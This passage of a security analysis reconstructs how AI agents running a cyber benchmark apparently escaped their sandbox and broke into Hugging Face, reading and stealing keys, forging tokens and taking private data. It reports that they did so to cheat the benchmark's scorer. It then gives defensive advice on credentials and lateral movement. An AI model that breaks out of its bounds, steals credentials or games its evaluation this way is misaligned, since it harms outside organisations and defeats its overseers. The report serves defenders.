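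Hugging Face also faults itself for having no admission policy, a set of rules that can reject new pods before they start, including any that ask for control of their node. Such a policy might not have stopped the first takeover. OpenAI says the agent entered a privileged workload through the node's management software and got root on the node from there. If that workload was already running, a check on new pods would have come too late. The policy would have been more useful some hours later, when agents started new privileged pods.

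At 19:59 on 11 July, six minutes after getting root on the node, the agents logged in to an internal database. They used the password from the worker's environment, more than 15 hours after the first leak. A password that lasted an hour would have expired by then, although the agents might have been able to read a new one from the same place. Hugging Face checked its records and found that the agents had read from the database but had not changed anything or made a bulk copy.

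Between 20:23 and 21:32 the agents read the cluster's stored secrets. One secret object held 136 keys. Kubernetes grants access to an object as a whole, so any program allowed to read one of the keys could read them all. Hugging Face traces everything that followed to this object. Splitting it up, and allowing each program to read only the keys it uses, would have greatly reduced how far the attack could spread from it. An intruder with root on a node could still have taken whatever the programs on that node were using, but a data-processing worker doesn't need a key to the company's private network.

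### What the 136 keys opened

The first key the agents used was that network key, which let new devices join Hugging Face's private network. At 21:23, while still reading secrets, they used it to enrol a machine of their own. They made 181 enrolments in total, mostly from the container on Modal, though these were not 181 separate machines. Hugging Face had made the key for its build automation, so the network admitted each new device to the subnets used by the build systems and gave it a route towards the source code. A single-use key would have limited the agents to one enrolment, and accepting the key only from the build machines' own addresses would have blocked enrolment from outside.

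At 22:43 the agents turned to the broker, a service through which Hugging Face's staff and programs reached its clusters. The company had given the broker a single credential for all the clusters and placed it in a built-in Kubernetes group with unrestricted rights. In Hugging Face's words, "one stolen system credential was therefore cluster-admin everywhere." The broker also returned its whole list of destinations, about 54 by OpenAI's count, in response to one request. According to Hugging Face, the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second.

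If the broker had used a separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights it needed there, a credential stolen from one cluster would not have given access to the others. Hugging Face shut the broker down and is rebuilding it.

The agents also stole a signing key, and by 09:50 on 12 July they had used it to make a token that Hugging Face's internal storage accepted. The control for this is to keep the key inside a separate service that signs tokens on request but never releases the key. An intruder might still trick the service into signing something, but only until they are shut out, whereas a copied key works until someone replaces it.

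On 12 July the agents gathered more credentials, including ones for production databases, Hugging Face's internal messaging system and dozens of outside services. Just before 01:00 on 13 July they downloaded source code through the private network. The company cut off their access later that day, and the last agent action it recovered was at 14:14.

Delinea describes the intrusion as twelve steps, ten of which consisted of reading a credential. That count is too high, since its own labels mark only four steps as reads, and the others include running code and logging in. Its broader point still holds, since once inside, the agents mostly presented credentials that were genuine or that they had made with genuine keys, and the systems that received them accepted them, as they were designed to.

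### How large the attack was

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters. (These are groups of related actions and have nothing to do with Kubernetes clusters.) The daily totals come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox, setting up a base |
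| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face, moving through its clusters and network |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Theft of data, attempts to stay, clean-up |

The campaign lasted about four and a half days, but the agents were inside Hugging Face for only the last two and a half. More than a quarter of the actions came before 11 July, the day they got in. According to Delinea, the phases that reached the company's internal systems account for only 271 of the 17,600 actions, or 1.5%. Most of the rest were failures. One person could read through the 271 decisive actions in an afternoon, but someone would first have to pick them out.

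The total of 17,613 actions is also an undercount. Hugging Face took the actions from logs that the agents had left on the Modal container and matched them with its own records, and it described the attacker as a single agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and Wijk and colleagues found from its transcripts that roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's total comes to about 25 actions per agent, although many of the transcripts are millions of tokens long. Even though much of that text concerned other work, Hugging Face probably recovered only a fraction of what the agents did.

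### What they took and what they left alone

Hugging Face found that the agents had read five customer datasets and seen records of search queries sent to the dataset service. The names and files of all five datasets suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related benchmark. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories, a private 731 MB CyberGym file and a smaller CyberGym archive. The agents also searched Hugging Face's internal Slack messages, according to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*.

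Some of what the agents took ended up in public. They put rows from private datasets into public ones, and they encrypted the smaller archive before uploading it to a public dataset. Swarm traces found Hugging Face keys in data that the agents had left on public links, which were still online more than two months later. Hugging Face had revoked the keys in July, so they no longer worked by then. But for some days, anyone who found the links could have had working credentials to the company's systems, a harm that is easy to miss when counting stolen files.

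The agents altered no public models or datasets. In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had also checked its container images and published packages and found them clean. Agents changed a private repository and triggered its build pipeline, but nothing from that change reached production.

Several controls limited the damage without anyone having to notice the intruders. The cloud provider's permission rules denied every attempt to change cloud resources, as well as 84 operations against the credential store and the cluster keys. The agents could not reach the production database behind Hugging Face's main site because it accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses.

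The damage was limited partly by the agents' own choices. They had marked their destructive cloud requests as dry runs, which test whether a request would be allowed without changing anything. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes an agent that decided against deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's systems because of "huge ethical risks", but kept using its stolen access. The short list of damage is therefore poor evidence of what the agents could have destroyed. The denied requests are some evidence of how Hugging Face's cloud permissions worked, but much less can be inferred from them about the clusters where the agents were administrators.

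To clean up, Hugging Face replaced all the credentials its infrastructure used, even on clusters the agents had never entered, and rebuilt a core cluster from scratch. The agents had stolen so many shared and long-lived keys that the company could not prove which systems they had stayed out of.

### Why they did it

Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to their test. In the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the company calls the whole intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation. OpenAI also describes agents looking for solutions online.

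Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had little need for an answer key because they had worked out how to calculate the flags within hours of starting to look. But they believed the scorer would check whether an agent had got its flag through the specified vulnerability, and an honest record of an impossible task could not pass that check. They thought Hugging Face might host files from other ExploitGym runs and hoped these would show how the scorer decided.

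The agents broke into Hugging Face to get around a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They could have submitted the flags they had calculated, and it seems they would have passed.

The account by Wijk and colleagues deserves the most weight on motive, because they had about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer motive from the agents' actions. However, they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and found that these readers made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. Still, with either motive, the agents would behave in much the same way inside Hugging Face, going after anything connected with the benchmark and ignoring nearly everything else.

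It is less clear whether the agents achieved their objectives. OpenAI writes that they "successfully completed" them. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the agents had a general method of fooling the scorer by 13 July, and attribute the attack's decline on 12 July partly to a lack of useful results. Many agents' runs also ended that morning, for reasons the researchers could not establish. OpenAI may mean only that the agents obtained the benchmark files.

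### Where the two companies disagree

The accounts give the same route but differ on the timing of several events and on how far the agents got. In the table, Hugging Face's figures come from Delinea's retelling, except in the first row, where they come from Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Event | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| First root command on the outside machine | 9 July, 04:01 | 9 July, 11:34 |
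| Activity inside a worker's pod | 11 July, 10:10 (reading its token) | 11 July, 16:07 (first command) |
| First device enrolled in the private network | 11 July, 21:23 | 12 July, 22:59 |
| Broker credential used | 11 July, 22:43 | Around midnight on 11 July |
| Clusters with administrator rights | Two within a second, then most of those sharing the credential | One, plus a privileged pod in another |
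| Use of forged tokens | Seen reading only the agents' own private datasets | Downloading a private file from a user's account |

Time zones can't explain the time differences, which range from a little over an hour to more than a day and don't all run in the same direction. OpenAI reports that an agent found important keys in a secret object at 19:32 on 11 July, almost an hour before the period when Hugging Face says the secrets were read. One likely reason is that the companies worked from different records and each listed the first event it could confirm. Wijk and colleagues say they had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts they received didn't include them. In the second row, the companies may also be describing different kinds of events, since the file-reading flaw could have exposed the token before any command ran.

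The Hugging Face and OpenAI timelines imply different amounts of time for a defender to respond. By Hugging Face's timeline, the agents took about twelve and a half hours to get from the worker's token to the broker. By OpenAI's, they took about eight hours from the first command. Because 11 July was a Saturday, a company whose staff went home on Friday evening could have missed all of this on either timeline.

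The disagreement about clusters is harder to resolve. According to OpenAI's summary, the agents had administrator-equivalent access to one cluster and a privileged pod in another. Its detailed narrative mentions a pod in a further cluster and concludes that the agents had administrative and host-level access across "multiple" clusters. It also describes the access gained through the broker as read-only, which seems inconsistent with calling it administrator-equivalent. According to Hugging Face, the stolen credential carried full rights on every cluster that shared it, and the agents reached most of those clusters.

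The cluster counts from Hugging Face and OpenAI may differ because Hugging Face seems to include every cluster on which the agents held administrator rights, while OpenAI seems to include only those on which it could confirm the agents used them. Defenders should plan around Hugging Face's count, because an intruder who holds such rights for even a minute may have left something behind, whether or not there is a record of it.

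OpenAI's account of the forged tokens is worse news for Hugging Face's users than Hugging Face's own account. It is probably also more complete, because OpenAI could examine what its agents had done with the tokens and published after Hugging Face.

The accounts are not fully independent, so their agreement only partly confirms what they say. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for their data, and OpenAI could redact their text, though they state that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Swarm traces used public links and had no ties to OpenAI of this kind, and Hugging Face confirmed that the material found through those links matched its own evidence.

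### What was unusual about the case

Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target, and the company did not know for several days that its agents had carried out the attack. After Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered the connection. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found while investigating its own systems, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because of the break-in.

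The agents were also running under conditions that customers don't get. OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber activity because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and it had trained the internal model to be highly persistent. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its task, and found that the instructions and scaffolding used in its products could reduce this more than a hundredfold. That is a large reduction for fairly little effort, but a hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of 700 agents, and it took only one to find the dataset flaw that let the others in. The product instructions also don't help against criminals, who can write different ones.

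Few attackers could afford an effort on this scale. OpenAI has not published what the agents' computing cost, but Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of AI credits just to analyse the transcripts. In December, a typical successful attack on the AI Security Institute's hardest test network cost $168. Repeating the intrusion would cost less than this comparison suggests, because the agents spent most of their effort on other ways to cheat and had to discover the route as they went. Once one agent had run code on a worker, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent did the same on another, even though that model never got through the institute's network by itself.

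An attacker with a harmful goal would probably have used the same access differently. These agents were after a few benchmark files, and with administrator rights on a company's clusters, they mostly looked around. A thief could have searched for customers' private models, and an extortionist could have tried to destroy data. But a human criminal might have been more careful to avoid detection and would have had more to lose from being caught.

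Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, a program that a student released as an experiment in 1988, disabling much of the early internet. He asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the computer crime law it used against the student. A prosecutor would have trouble showing that anyone intended the break-in, because OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox, whereas the student meant his program to enter other people's computers.

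## Stolen credentials and the identity systems that issue them

An attack agent moves from one system to the next by repeating four steps. It finds something that looks like a credential, tests whether it works, learns what it permits, and uses that access to find the next one. The intruder who copied a database in May 2026 repeated these steps three times, using cloud credentials to get an SSH key and then the SSH key to get a database password. A company can slow this process by storing fewer credentials, making stolen ones expire or fail on other machines, and limiting what each one can access.

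### Why each turn of the loop is cheap

Finding credentials mostly involves reading through text. Conventional scanners look for known patterns, such as the fixed prefix that some services put on their keys. A language model can also recognize a password described in an ordinary message, such as "same as last year's but ending in 2026", and work out the current password.

Testing stolen credentials is easy to automate. For *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) searched about ten million websites for keys their owners had published by mistake. They found about two million strings that might be credentials for 14 services, and checked them using harmless requests that reveal only whether a key works. Only 1,748 of the strings worked, fewer than one in a thousand. A person testing keys by hand would give up at that rate, but an agent can write a script to test them all. An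 agent's false claims to have credentials were a problem in the 2025 espionage campaign, and testing exposes such claims immediately.

Many services let callers look up their own permissions. Kubernetes has a request for this, and the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion used it to check what their new tokens allowed. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants*, an analysis of that intrusion, points out that management consoles and security scanners make the same request for legitimate reasons, so a single request is weak evidence of an attack.

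An attack agent benefits from checking each stolen credential, because some give much more access than others. The working keys that Demir and colleagues found included 119 GitHub tokens, which together gave access to 9,720 repositories. One token gave access to 3,496 of them, and at least one gave access to none.

Of those repositories, 4,270 were private, and private code is a good place to find more credentials. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* estimates that internal repositories are roughly six times as likely as public ones to contain a hardcoded secret, meaning one written directly into the code. GitGuardian sells tools that find such secrets. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) quotes GitGuardian's figure that 4.61% of public repositories contained one in 2024. Six times that is about 28%. At that rate, a token that gives access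 to ten internal repositories would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one secret (1 − 0.72¹⁰). The chance of finding a working secret is probably lower, because careless teams tend to leave secrets in many of their repositories, and a secret in old code may no longer work.

The loop of using stolen credentials to find more tends to die out, like an epidemic, if each working credential leads on average to fewer than one other. A company can therefore become much safer without finding every stored secret. But the average can be misleading when one token out of 119 gives access to more than a third of the repositories, since an agent needs to find only one such token.

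Failed attempts cost little. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour in the AI Security Institute's hardest test, so a failed six-minute attempt would cost about $1.10.

### Why login checks miss machine credentials

Multi-factor login asks a person for something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. When a program logs in to another service, no one is there to provide the code. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, accept that asking a service account to log in again is not always feasible. Their draft guidance, which NIST wrote with other US security agencies, suggests checking the context instead. A service can check whether the request comes from a registered machine and an approved network, whether it fits the account's usual behaviour, and whether the caller holds a particular key.

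Software that detects unusual logins has a similar gap. It can flag an employee who signs in from two continents on the same morning, but it can't detect someone reading a key from a file, because that isn't a login. Many machine credentials are also sent straight to the service that accepts them, so the identity provider has no record of their use. Delinea notes that the agents' requests to Hugging Face came from unusual places, but nothing checked their origin.

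Machine credentials should be easier to monitor than people's because their normal use varies less. Brackwater's data-processing worker, for example, reads from only one storage service, from one of eight nodes. According to trackr.live, Amazon's GuardDuty can raise an alert when someone uses a cloud machine's credentials away from that machine. An agent can avoid that alert by working from the compromised machine. Alerts that count requests from each address can also miss an intruder that spreads its requests over several addresses. The intruder of May 2026 used 11 for its cloud requests, according to Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*.

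A separate article by GitGuardian cites IBM's 2025 finding that companies take up to 186 days to identify breaches that begin with stolen credentials. An agent that needs only a weekend could finish its attack months before the company identifies the breach.

### Exposed secrets in 2025 and 2026

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits (saved changes to code) in 2025, which it reports as a 34% increase. It had earlier published a count of 23.77 million for 2024, which would make the increase only about 21%, so it has probably revised its figures or its method. On either figure, leaks grew more slowly than commits, which rose 43%. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* cautions that the count depends on how GitGuardian handles duplicates and what its detectors recognise, and that detecting a secret doesn't show that it worked.

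AI coding tools may account for part of the increase in leaked secrets. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The tool may not have caused the difference, because its users may be less experienced or build more things that need keys. Leaked keys for AI services were also among the fastest-growing kinds of secret, up 81% to about 1.3 million.

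To an attacker, how long leaked secrets keep working matters more than how many leak in a year. GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 and found that nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and just over 64% in January 2026. About 9% of the secrets that worked in January 2025 had therefore stopped working a year later. At that rate, it would take more than seven years for half of the rest to stop working.

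ASIS International's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives a much shorter time to fix a secret leaked in a GitHub repository, a median of 94 days. That figure comes from the telecoms company Verizon's annual study of data breaches. Both figures could be right if Verizon counted only secrets that somebody eventually fixed.

Demir and colleagues emailed the owners of keys they had found on websites, then checked the results every day. The keys had been public for 12 months on average, and one belonged to a bank that regulators consider important to the whole financial system. After two weeks, half of the exposures had disappeared from the websites, but the number of working keys had fallen by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. After almost six months, 660 still worked. Deleting a key from a web page does little good by itself, because the key remains in any copies already made of the page, including those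 in public web archives.

Scanning source code would have missed many of these keys. Of the exposures in JavaScript files, 62% were in bundles, the combined files that build tools produce when a company publishes its website. A company that checks only its repositories can therefore conclude that its keys are safe when any visitor to its website can read them.

Public leaks are only part of what an intruder can find. About 28% of the incidents GitGuardian recorded began entirely outside code repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste passwords while rushing to fix something. A malicious program called Shai-Hulud 2 stole data from 6,943 machines, most of which ran build pipelines. GitGuardian analysed that data and found 33,185 different secrets, nearly five per machine.

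Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities has overtaken stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in the study's 19 years. Passwork, a password manager company, adds that credential abuse was the first step in 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. So in two thirds of the breaches that involved credential abuse, attackers got in some other way and used credentials later. The data end in October 2025, so they mostly describe human attackers. But the agents at Hugging Face also got most of their credentials after exploiting a flaw.

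### Which thefts do the most damage

The table ranks five kinds of credential from least to most damaging, assuming that the accounts involved are about equally important.

| Stolen credential | What the thief can do | What ends the access |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring token | Act as one account for a while | Time |
| Static password or key | Act as one account indefinitely | Someone changes it |
| Shared administrator credential | Control every system that accepts it | Replacing it on all those systems |
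| Right to issue tokens | Get new tokens for other accounts | Removing the right and cancelling the tokens already issued |
| Signing key | Make tokens for any account, with no record at the issuer | Every system that checks tokens stops trusting the key |

Accounts rarely have the same access, so losing an administrator token that expires in ten minutes can be worse than losing a permanent password for a test database. The type of credential mostly indicates how hard it will be to end the thief's access.

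A shared administrator credential, such as the one in Hugging Face's broker, makes a theft harder to investigate and fix. Delinea points out that nobody can tell which system used the credential, because all of them present the same one. Replacing it also disrupts every system that uses it, which gives the company a reason to delay.

The third and fourth places are close, and in Kubernetes they overlap, because a full administrator of a cluster can normally issue tokens too. The right to issue tokens ranks higher because it is easy to overlook, since it looks like a routine permission and the identity system creates the tokens through its normal process. Since version 1.33, Kubernetes has by default limited which audiences a node may request tokens for. According to trackr.live, this limit would very likely not have stopped the agents at Hugging Face, because it does not restrict which accounts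 a node may request tokens for, and the agents needed an audience that nearly every pod uses.

An attacker who steals a signing key can forge credentials without going through the issuer. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe two earlier attacks by people. In the SolarWinds compromise, discovered in 2020, intruders forged signed login statements, which let them bypass multi-factor login. In the other case, which Microsoft analysed in 2023, foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to read government email and took more than 60,000 messages from a single agency. The key should have worked only for commercial accounts, but the email systems failed to check this.

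Services can stop some forged tokens, so Delinea goes a little too far when it says that such tokens give detection "nothing to work with". A service can reject a correctly signed token if it names an account with no rights there, as trackr.live notes. A service can also get tokens directly from the issuer instead of accepting them from the caller. In this arrangement, which Galluzzo and Regenscheid call back-channel presentation, the caller sends only a reference, which the service uses to fetch the token. The issuer has no entry for a forged token, so there is nothing to fetch. However, the service then depends on being able to reach the issuer.

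### Workload identity in place of stored secrets

With workload identity, the platform that runs a program confirms the program's identity, and an identity system then issues it a short-lived credential. Brackwater's worker could present its Kubernetes token to the cloud provider and get a storage credential that lasts an hour. Brackwater would then need no permanent storage key that someone could paste into code or a chat message. This is the best remedy for the leaks that GitGuardian counts, but many companies have yet to adopt it. GitGuardian found that 60.4% of identities still held long-lived secrets.

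Machine identity with expiring tokens doesn't protect against an intruder who is already running code in the worker, because the platform issues tokens to any code running there. It also doesn't correct excessive permissions. The storage driver at Hugging Face had a proper machine identity and expiring tokens, but its role allowed it to create pods anywhere in the cluster. Some outside services accept only permanent keys, so Brackwater would still need a secrets store for those.

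### What a shorter lifetime buys

Suppose an agent steals a token from Brackwater's worker as soon as the token is issued, and needs six minutes for each step, the time the Hugging Face agents took between getting root on a node and logging in to a database. The agent would have time for 240 steps with a 24-hour token and 10 with a one-hour token, but a five-minute token would expire before it finished the first step. If it stole the token at a random point in the token's lifetime, it would have about half as long on average, enough for 120 steps with the 24-hour token, five with the one-hour token and none with the five-minute token.

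If the agent keeps control of the worker instead of taking the token elsewhere, it can also read the tokens that follow. Kubernetes replaces the worker's token before it expires and puts the new one in the same place.

| Token lifetime | Steps with one stolen copy | Steps per day while controlling the worker | Longest use after losing the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 240 | 240 | 24 hours |
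| 1 hour | 10 | 240 | 1 hour |
| 5 minutes | 0 | 240 | 5 minutes |

A token's lifetime makes no difference while the agent controls the worker, because the agent can keep renewing the token. A short lifetime helps when a token leaks without the machine that renews it, for example in a log file, or after the defender has shut the intruder out. With 24-hour tokens, Brackwater could rebuild the worker on Saturday morning and an intruder could still be using the old token on Sunday.

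The zero in the table also somewhat understates what an attacker can do. Most of an agent's six minutes may be spent deciding what to do, and the request itself may take a second. An agent that plans first and then takes a fresh token can do a lot in five minutes.

The access an agent gains with the token can also outlast it. If a five-minute token opens a secrets store containing a permanent database password, the agent can keep the password. It might also use the token to create a new account. GitGuardian's claim that a credential which expires with its task "cannot hand an attacker durable access" holds only if everything the credential can read or create is also short-lived.

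Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that tokens last at most an hour, though organisations can adjust this limit according to their other protections. Five-minute tokens would be safer, but each program would need 288 a day instead of 24, and an identity provider outage of a few minutes would start to stop Brackwater's services. An hour is probably sensible for most of the company's programs, with shorter lifetimes for the few that can change what the cluster runs.

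Cancelling a token early is hard because many services check only its signature and expiry time. This is faster than contacting the issuer, but the services don't learn of cancellations. A common compromise is to give the program a short-lived access token, which it presents to services, and a longer-lived refresh token, which it presents to the issuer to get new access tokens. The company can then cut the program off at the issuer and wait for the last access token to expire. But a thief who takes the refresh token can renew access from anywhere until the issuer refuses, so Galluzzo and Regenscheid want machines' refresh tokens to come with further controls, such as registration of the machine.

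### Tokens that work only for their owner

An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who presents it. A bound token works only for a caller that can also prove it holds a particular private key, which is never sent with the token.

Mutual TLS is one way to bind a token to a private key held by the client. TLS is the encryption that protects web traffic, and normally only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also has a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The service then accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short statement for each request, giving the address it is calling and the time. The service checks the signature against the key specified in the token.

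Either method would stop a thief who had only the token. But if Brackwater kept the private key in a file next to the token, a flaw that exposed one file would probably expose both. Keeping the key in a hardware chip prevents copying, although an intruder running code on the machine could still use the chip to sign. With mutual TLS, if the encrypted connection ends at Brackwater's gateway, the services behind it can't check the client's key themselves and have to rely on the gateway's check. The gateway can forward DPoP's signed statement to them with the request.

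Even with these gaps, binding forces the intruder to keep working from the compromised machine. If the tokens had been bound, the agents that attacked Hugging Face from the container on Modal would have had to send that traffic through Hugging Face's own machines. Shutting down those machines would then have stopped the agents from using the tokens.

An audience restriction takes little effort to add and prevents a token for the storage service from working at the Kubernetes API server. It doesn't stop a thief who has the signing key, because they can sign tokens for any audience. According to trackr.live, it also doesn't stop someone who is allowed to request new tokens, because Kubernetes lets the requester choose the audience.

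### Better logins for people

Phishing-resistant login uses a security key or a passkey, which is a private key stored on the employee's device or in a password manager. The browser ties the login to the real site's address, so an employee who falls for a fake page has no password or code to give it. Brackwater should require this for all forty employees, since it blocks a common way of stealing staff accounts and costs little at that size. It also needs to remove the old methods, because an attacker can still ask for a password and a texted code if staff can log in with them.

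The protection ends once the employee has logged in, because a malicious program on the laptop can copy the session token from the browser. Galluzzo and Regenscheid describe device-bound session credentials, an emerging technique that ties the browser session to a key in the laptop's secure hardware. This makes a copied token much less useful on another device, though an intruder can still act through the laptop.

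Neither measure would have done much at Hugging Face, where the agents used machine credentials and published user tokens.

### Keeping the signing key out of reach

Galluzzo and Regenscheid would require hardware protection for signing keys in any US government system of moderate or high importance. Systems of high importance would need a hardware security module, a separate device that signs data without releasing the key. Systems of moderate importance could also use a secure chip in the server or an encrypted area of memory that the operating system can't read. Cloud providers offer signing services that work in a similar way. According to trackr.live, Amazon's service supports the type of signature Hugging Face used, so a company using that type could adopt the service without changing its token format.

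An intruder who takes over the program that is allowed to request signatures can still misuse the key, because the hardware will sign whatever that program submits. trackr.live's analysis proposes a small separate service in front of the key that would check the account, audience and lifetime in each proposed token, refuse any token that breaks its rules, and keep its own log. At Brackwater, such a service could refuse to sign any token for the deployment tool that lasts longer than ten minutes. An intruder could still get tokens that the rules allow, so the rules need to be narrow. If the service went down, the identity system could not issue new tokens.

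Replacing keys on a schedule offers less protection against a fast agent. Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend using a signing key for at most 30 days if a cloud provider shares it among customers, three months if it serves one customer, and a year on a company's own premises. Even the 30-day limit would give someone who steals a key at a random moment an average of 15 days to use it, which is far more than an agent needs. The agents at Hugging Face had used the stolen signing key within about half a day of reading the cluster's secrets.

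After a theft, the company has to replace the key at once, but services that check tokens keep a copy of the list of trusted keys, and some refresh it only every few hours. Until a service refreshes its list, it will accept new forgeries made with the old key. trackr.live suspects that most companies have never written down how long their services take to reject a replaced key. Brackwater could find out by replacing a key in an exercise and timing each service.

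### Metadata services and secret stores

Blocking pods from the cloud's metadata service would have stopped an important step in the intrusion at Hugging Face. The block is easy to set up, but programs that relied on the service will stop working until they get their own workload identities. It also works only while the intruder is confined to a pod, because someone who has taken over the node can request the node's credentials directly.

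The security of secrets that a company can't eliminate depends heavily on where it stores them. Many programs receive passwords through environment variables, which Delinea points out have no access rules of their own, no record of who read them and no expiry. A secrets store can provide all three, but it also puts many valuable secrets in one place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes a June 2024 case in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to the secrets of Spaces, its user-hosted applications, and advised affected users to replace them.

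Splitting the store prevents the problem that Hugging Face had with its 136-key object. If Brackwater kept the credentials used by its gateway, model, worker, pipeline and deployment tool in one object, any of the five programs could expose all five sets. After a split, each program could expose only its own. The benefit disappears if an intruder becomes administrator of the cluster. According to trackr.live, an intruder who has taken over a node can also read the secrets that programs there have already loaded. Reading them requires no request to the store, so the store's log would not record this.

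Encrypting the secret store protects against someone who steals the disk, but not against an agent that has a token with permission to read the secrets. Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, for example, has encrypted stored secrets by default since version 1.28, but its API server decrypts them for anyone with that permission.

### One file-reading flaw at Brackwater

Thirty insurers have uploaded 900 datasets to Brackwater. Brackwater's data-processing worker has a flaw that lets an uploaded file pull in the contents of other files on the worker, including its environment variables. The flaw does not let an attacker run code there. How much it exposes depends almost entirely on what Brackwater has given the worker.

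In the worst version, the worker holds a permanent storage key and a password for the customer database, which an engineer added during an outage and forgot to remove. The storage key gives access to all 900 datasets. The database accepts connections from the internet and stores the thirty insurers' gateway keys in readable form. From one file, the attacker therefore goes through the loop twice and can also use the model in any insurer's name.

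| What the worker holds | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|
| Permanent storage key and database password | 900 datasets and 30 gateway keys |
| Permanent storage key | 900 datasets |
| One-hour storage token for all datasets | 900 datasets, an hour at a time |
| Ten-minute storage token for one dataset | The dataset that the attacker uploaded |

Removing the forgotten password takes a few minutes and protects the gateway keys. Switching to a one-hour token helps little, because the attacker can upload another file and read the next token. Issuing a separate token for each job that opens only that job's dataset helps much more, because the attacker's file can then expose only a token for the attacker's own data.

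Restricting the storage token to the worker's network address would also help, because an attacker who can only read files cannot send requests from that address. It would not help if the attacker used a second flaw to run code on the worker. The ten-minute token would still limit the theft to one dataset at a time, but an attacker who stayed on the worker could collect the token for each insurer's job as it arrived. Brackwater would need to start a fresh worker for every job to prevent that.

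Brackwater needs a separate dispatcher that receives each upload, obtains the token for that job and passes it to the worker. If the worker could use its own identity to request a token for any dataset, an attacker who read that identity from a file could request tokens for all 900. The dispatcher can get tokens for every dataset, so it should never open a customer's file.

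## Movement between systems, persistence and eviction

How far an intruder can get from one foothold depends on how a company's permissions and flaws connect. Brackwater's data-processing worker might hold a token for only one dataset and still be dangerous, because it may share a machine with a tool that can change everything else. A graph of these connections makes it easier to see which ones matter.

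### Lateral movement as a search

Each point in the graph is a system or an identity. Points are also called nodes, but a node in Kubernetes is a machine. An arrow, or edge, from one point to another means that whoever controls the first can control the second or read what it stores. An edge can be a granted permission or an unintended flaw. Lateral movement is a search that starts at the intruder's foothold and follows edges to new points. The blast radius of a point is everything that can be reached from it by following edges.

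A simplified graph of Brackwater has ten points and twelve edges:

| From | To | Reason for the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Uploaded datasets | Storage key |
| Worker | The worker's machine | A flaw in container isolation |
| The worker's machine | Deployment tool | The tool runs on that machine |
| Deployment tool | Gateway, model endpoint, build pipeline, customer database | It can start pods that use their secrets |
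| Model endpoint | Model weights | Storage key |
| Build pipeline | Registry | Publishing token |
| Registry | Gateway, model endpoint, deployment tool | They run images from the registry |

An intruder on the worker can reach all nine other points. If Brackwater moves the deployment tool to a machine that never runs workers, the third edge disappears and the intruder can reach only the datasets and the worker's own machine.

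Most of the other edges matter much less. Removing any one of five of them would protect nothing, because the intruder could reach the same place by another path. If Brackwater stopped the deployment tool from touching the gateway, for example, the intruder could go through the build pipeline and alter the gateway's image in the registry. Fixing the flaw in container isolation would protect slightly more than moving the deployment tool, because it would leave only the datasets within the intruder's reach. But Brackwater can fix only the flaws it knows about, whereas it can always check where its deployment tool runs.

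Now suppose that an engineer, while testing a new file converter, let workers upload packages to the registry without logging in and never turned the setting off. This adds an edge from the worker to the registry, so the intruder can reach all nine points again at the next deployment. JFrog's Artifactory, the registry OpenAI used, has a similar setting called anonymous access, which is off by default and which JFrog advises against in production. ToolsLib (2026) reports that attackers could combine several flaws in Artifactory into a critical attack if its owner had enabled anonymous access.

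### Why parallel agents find forgotten edges

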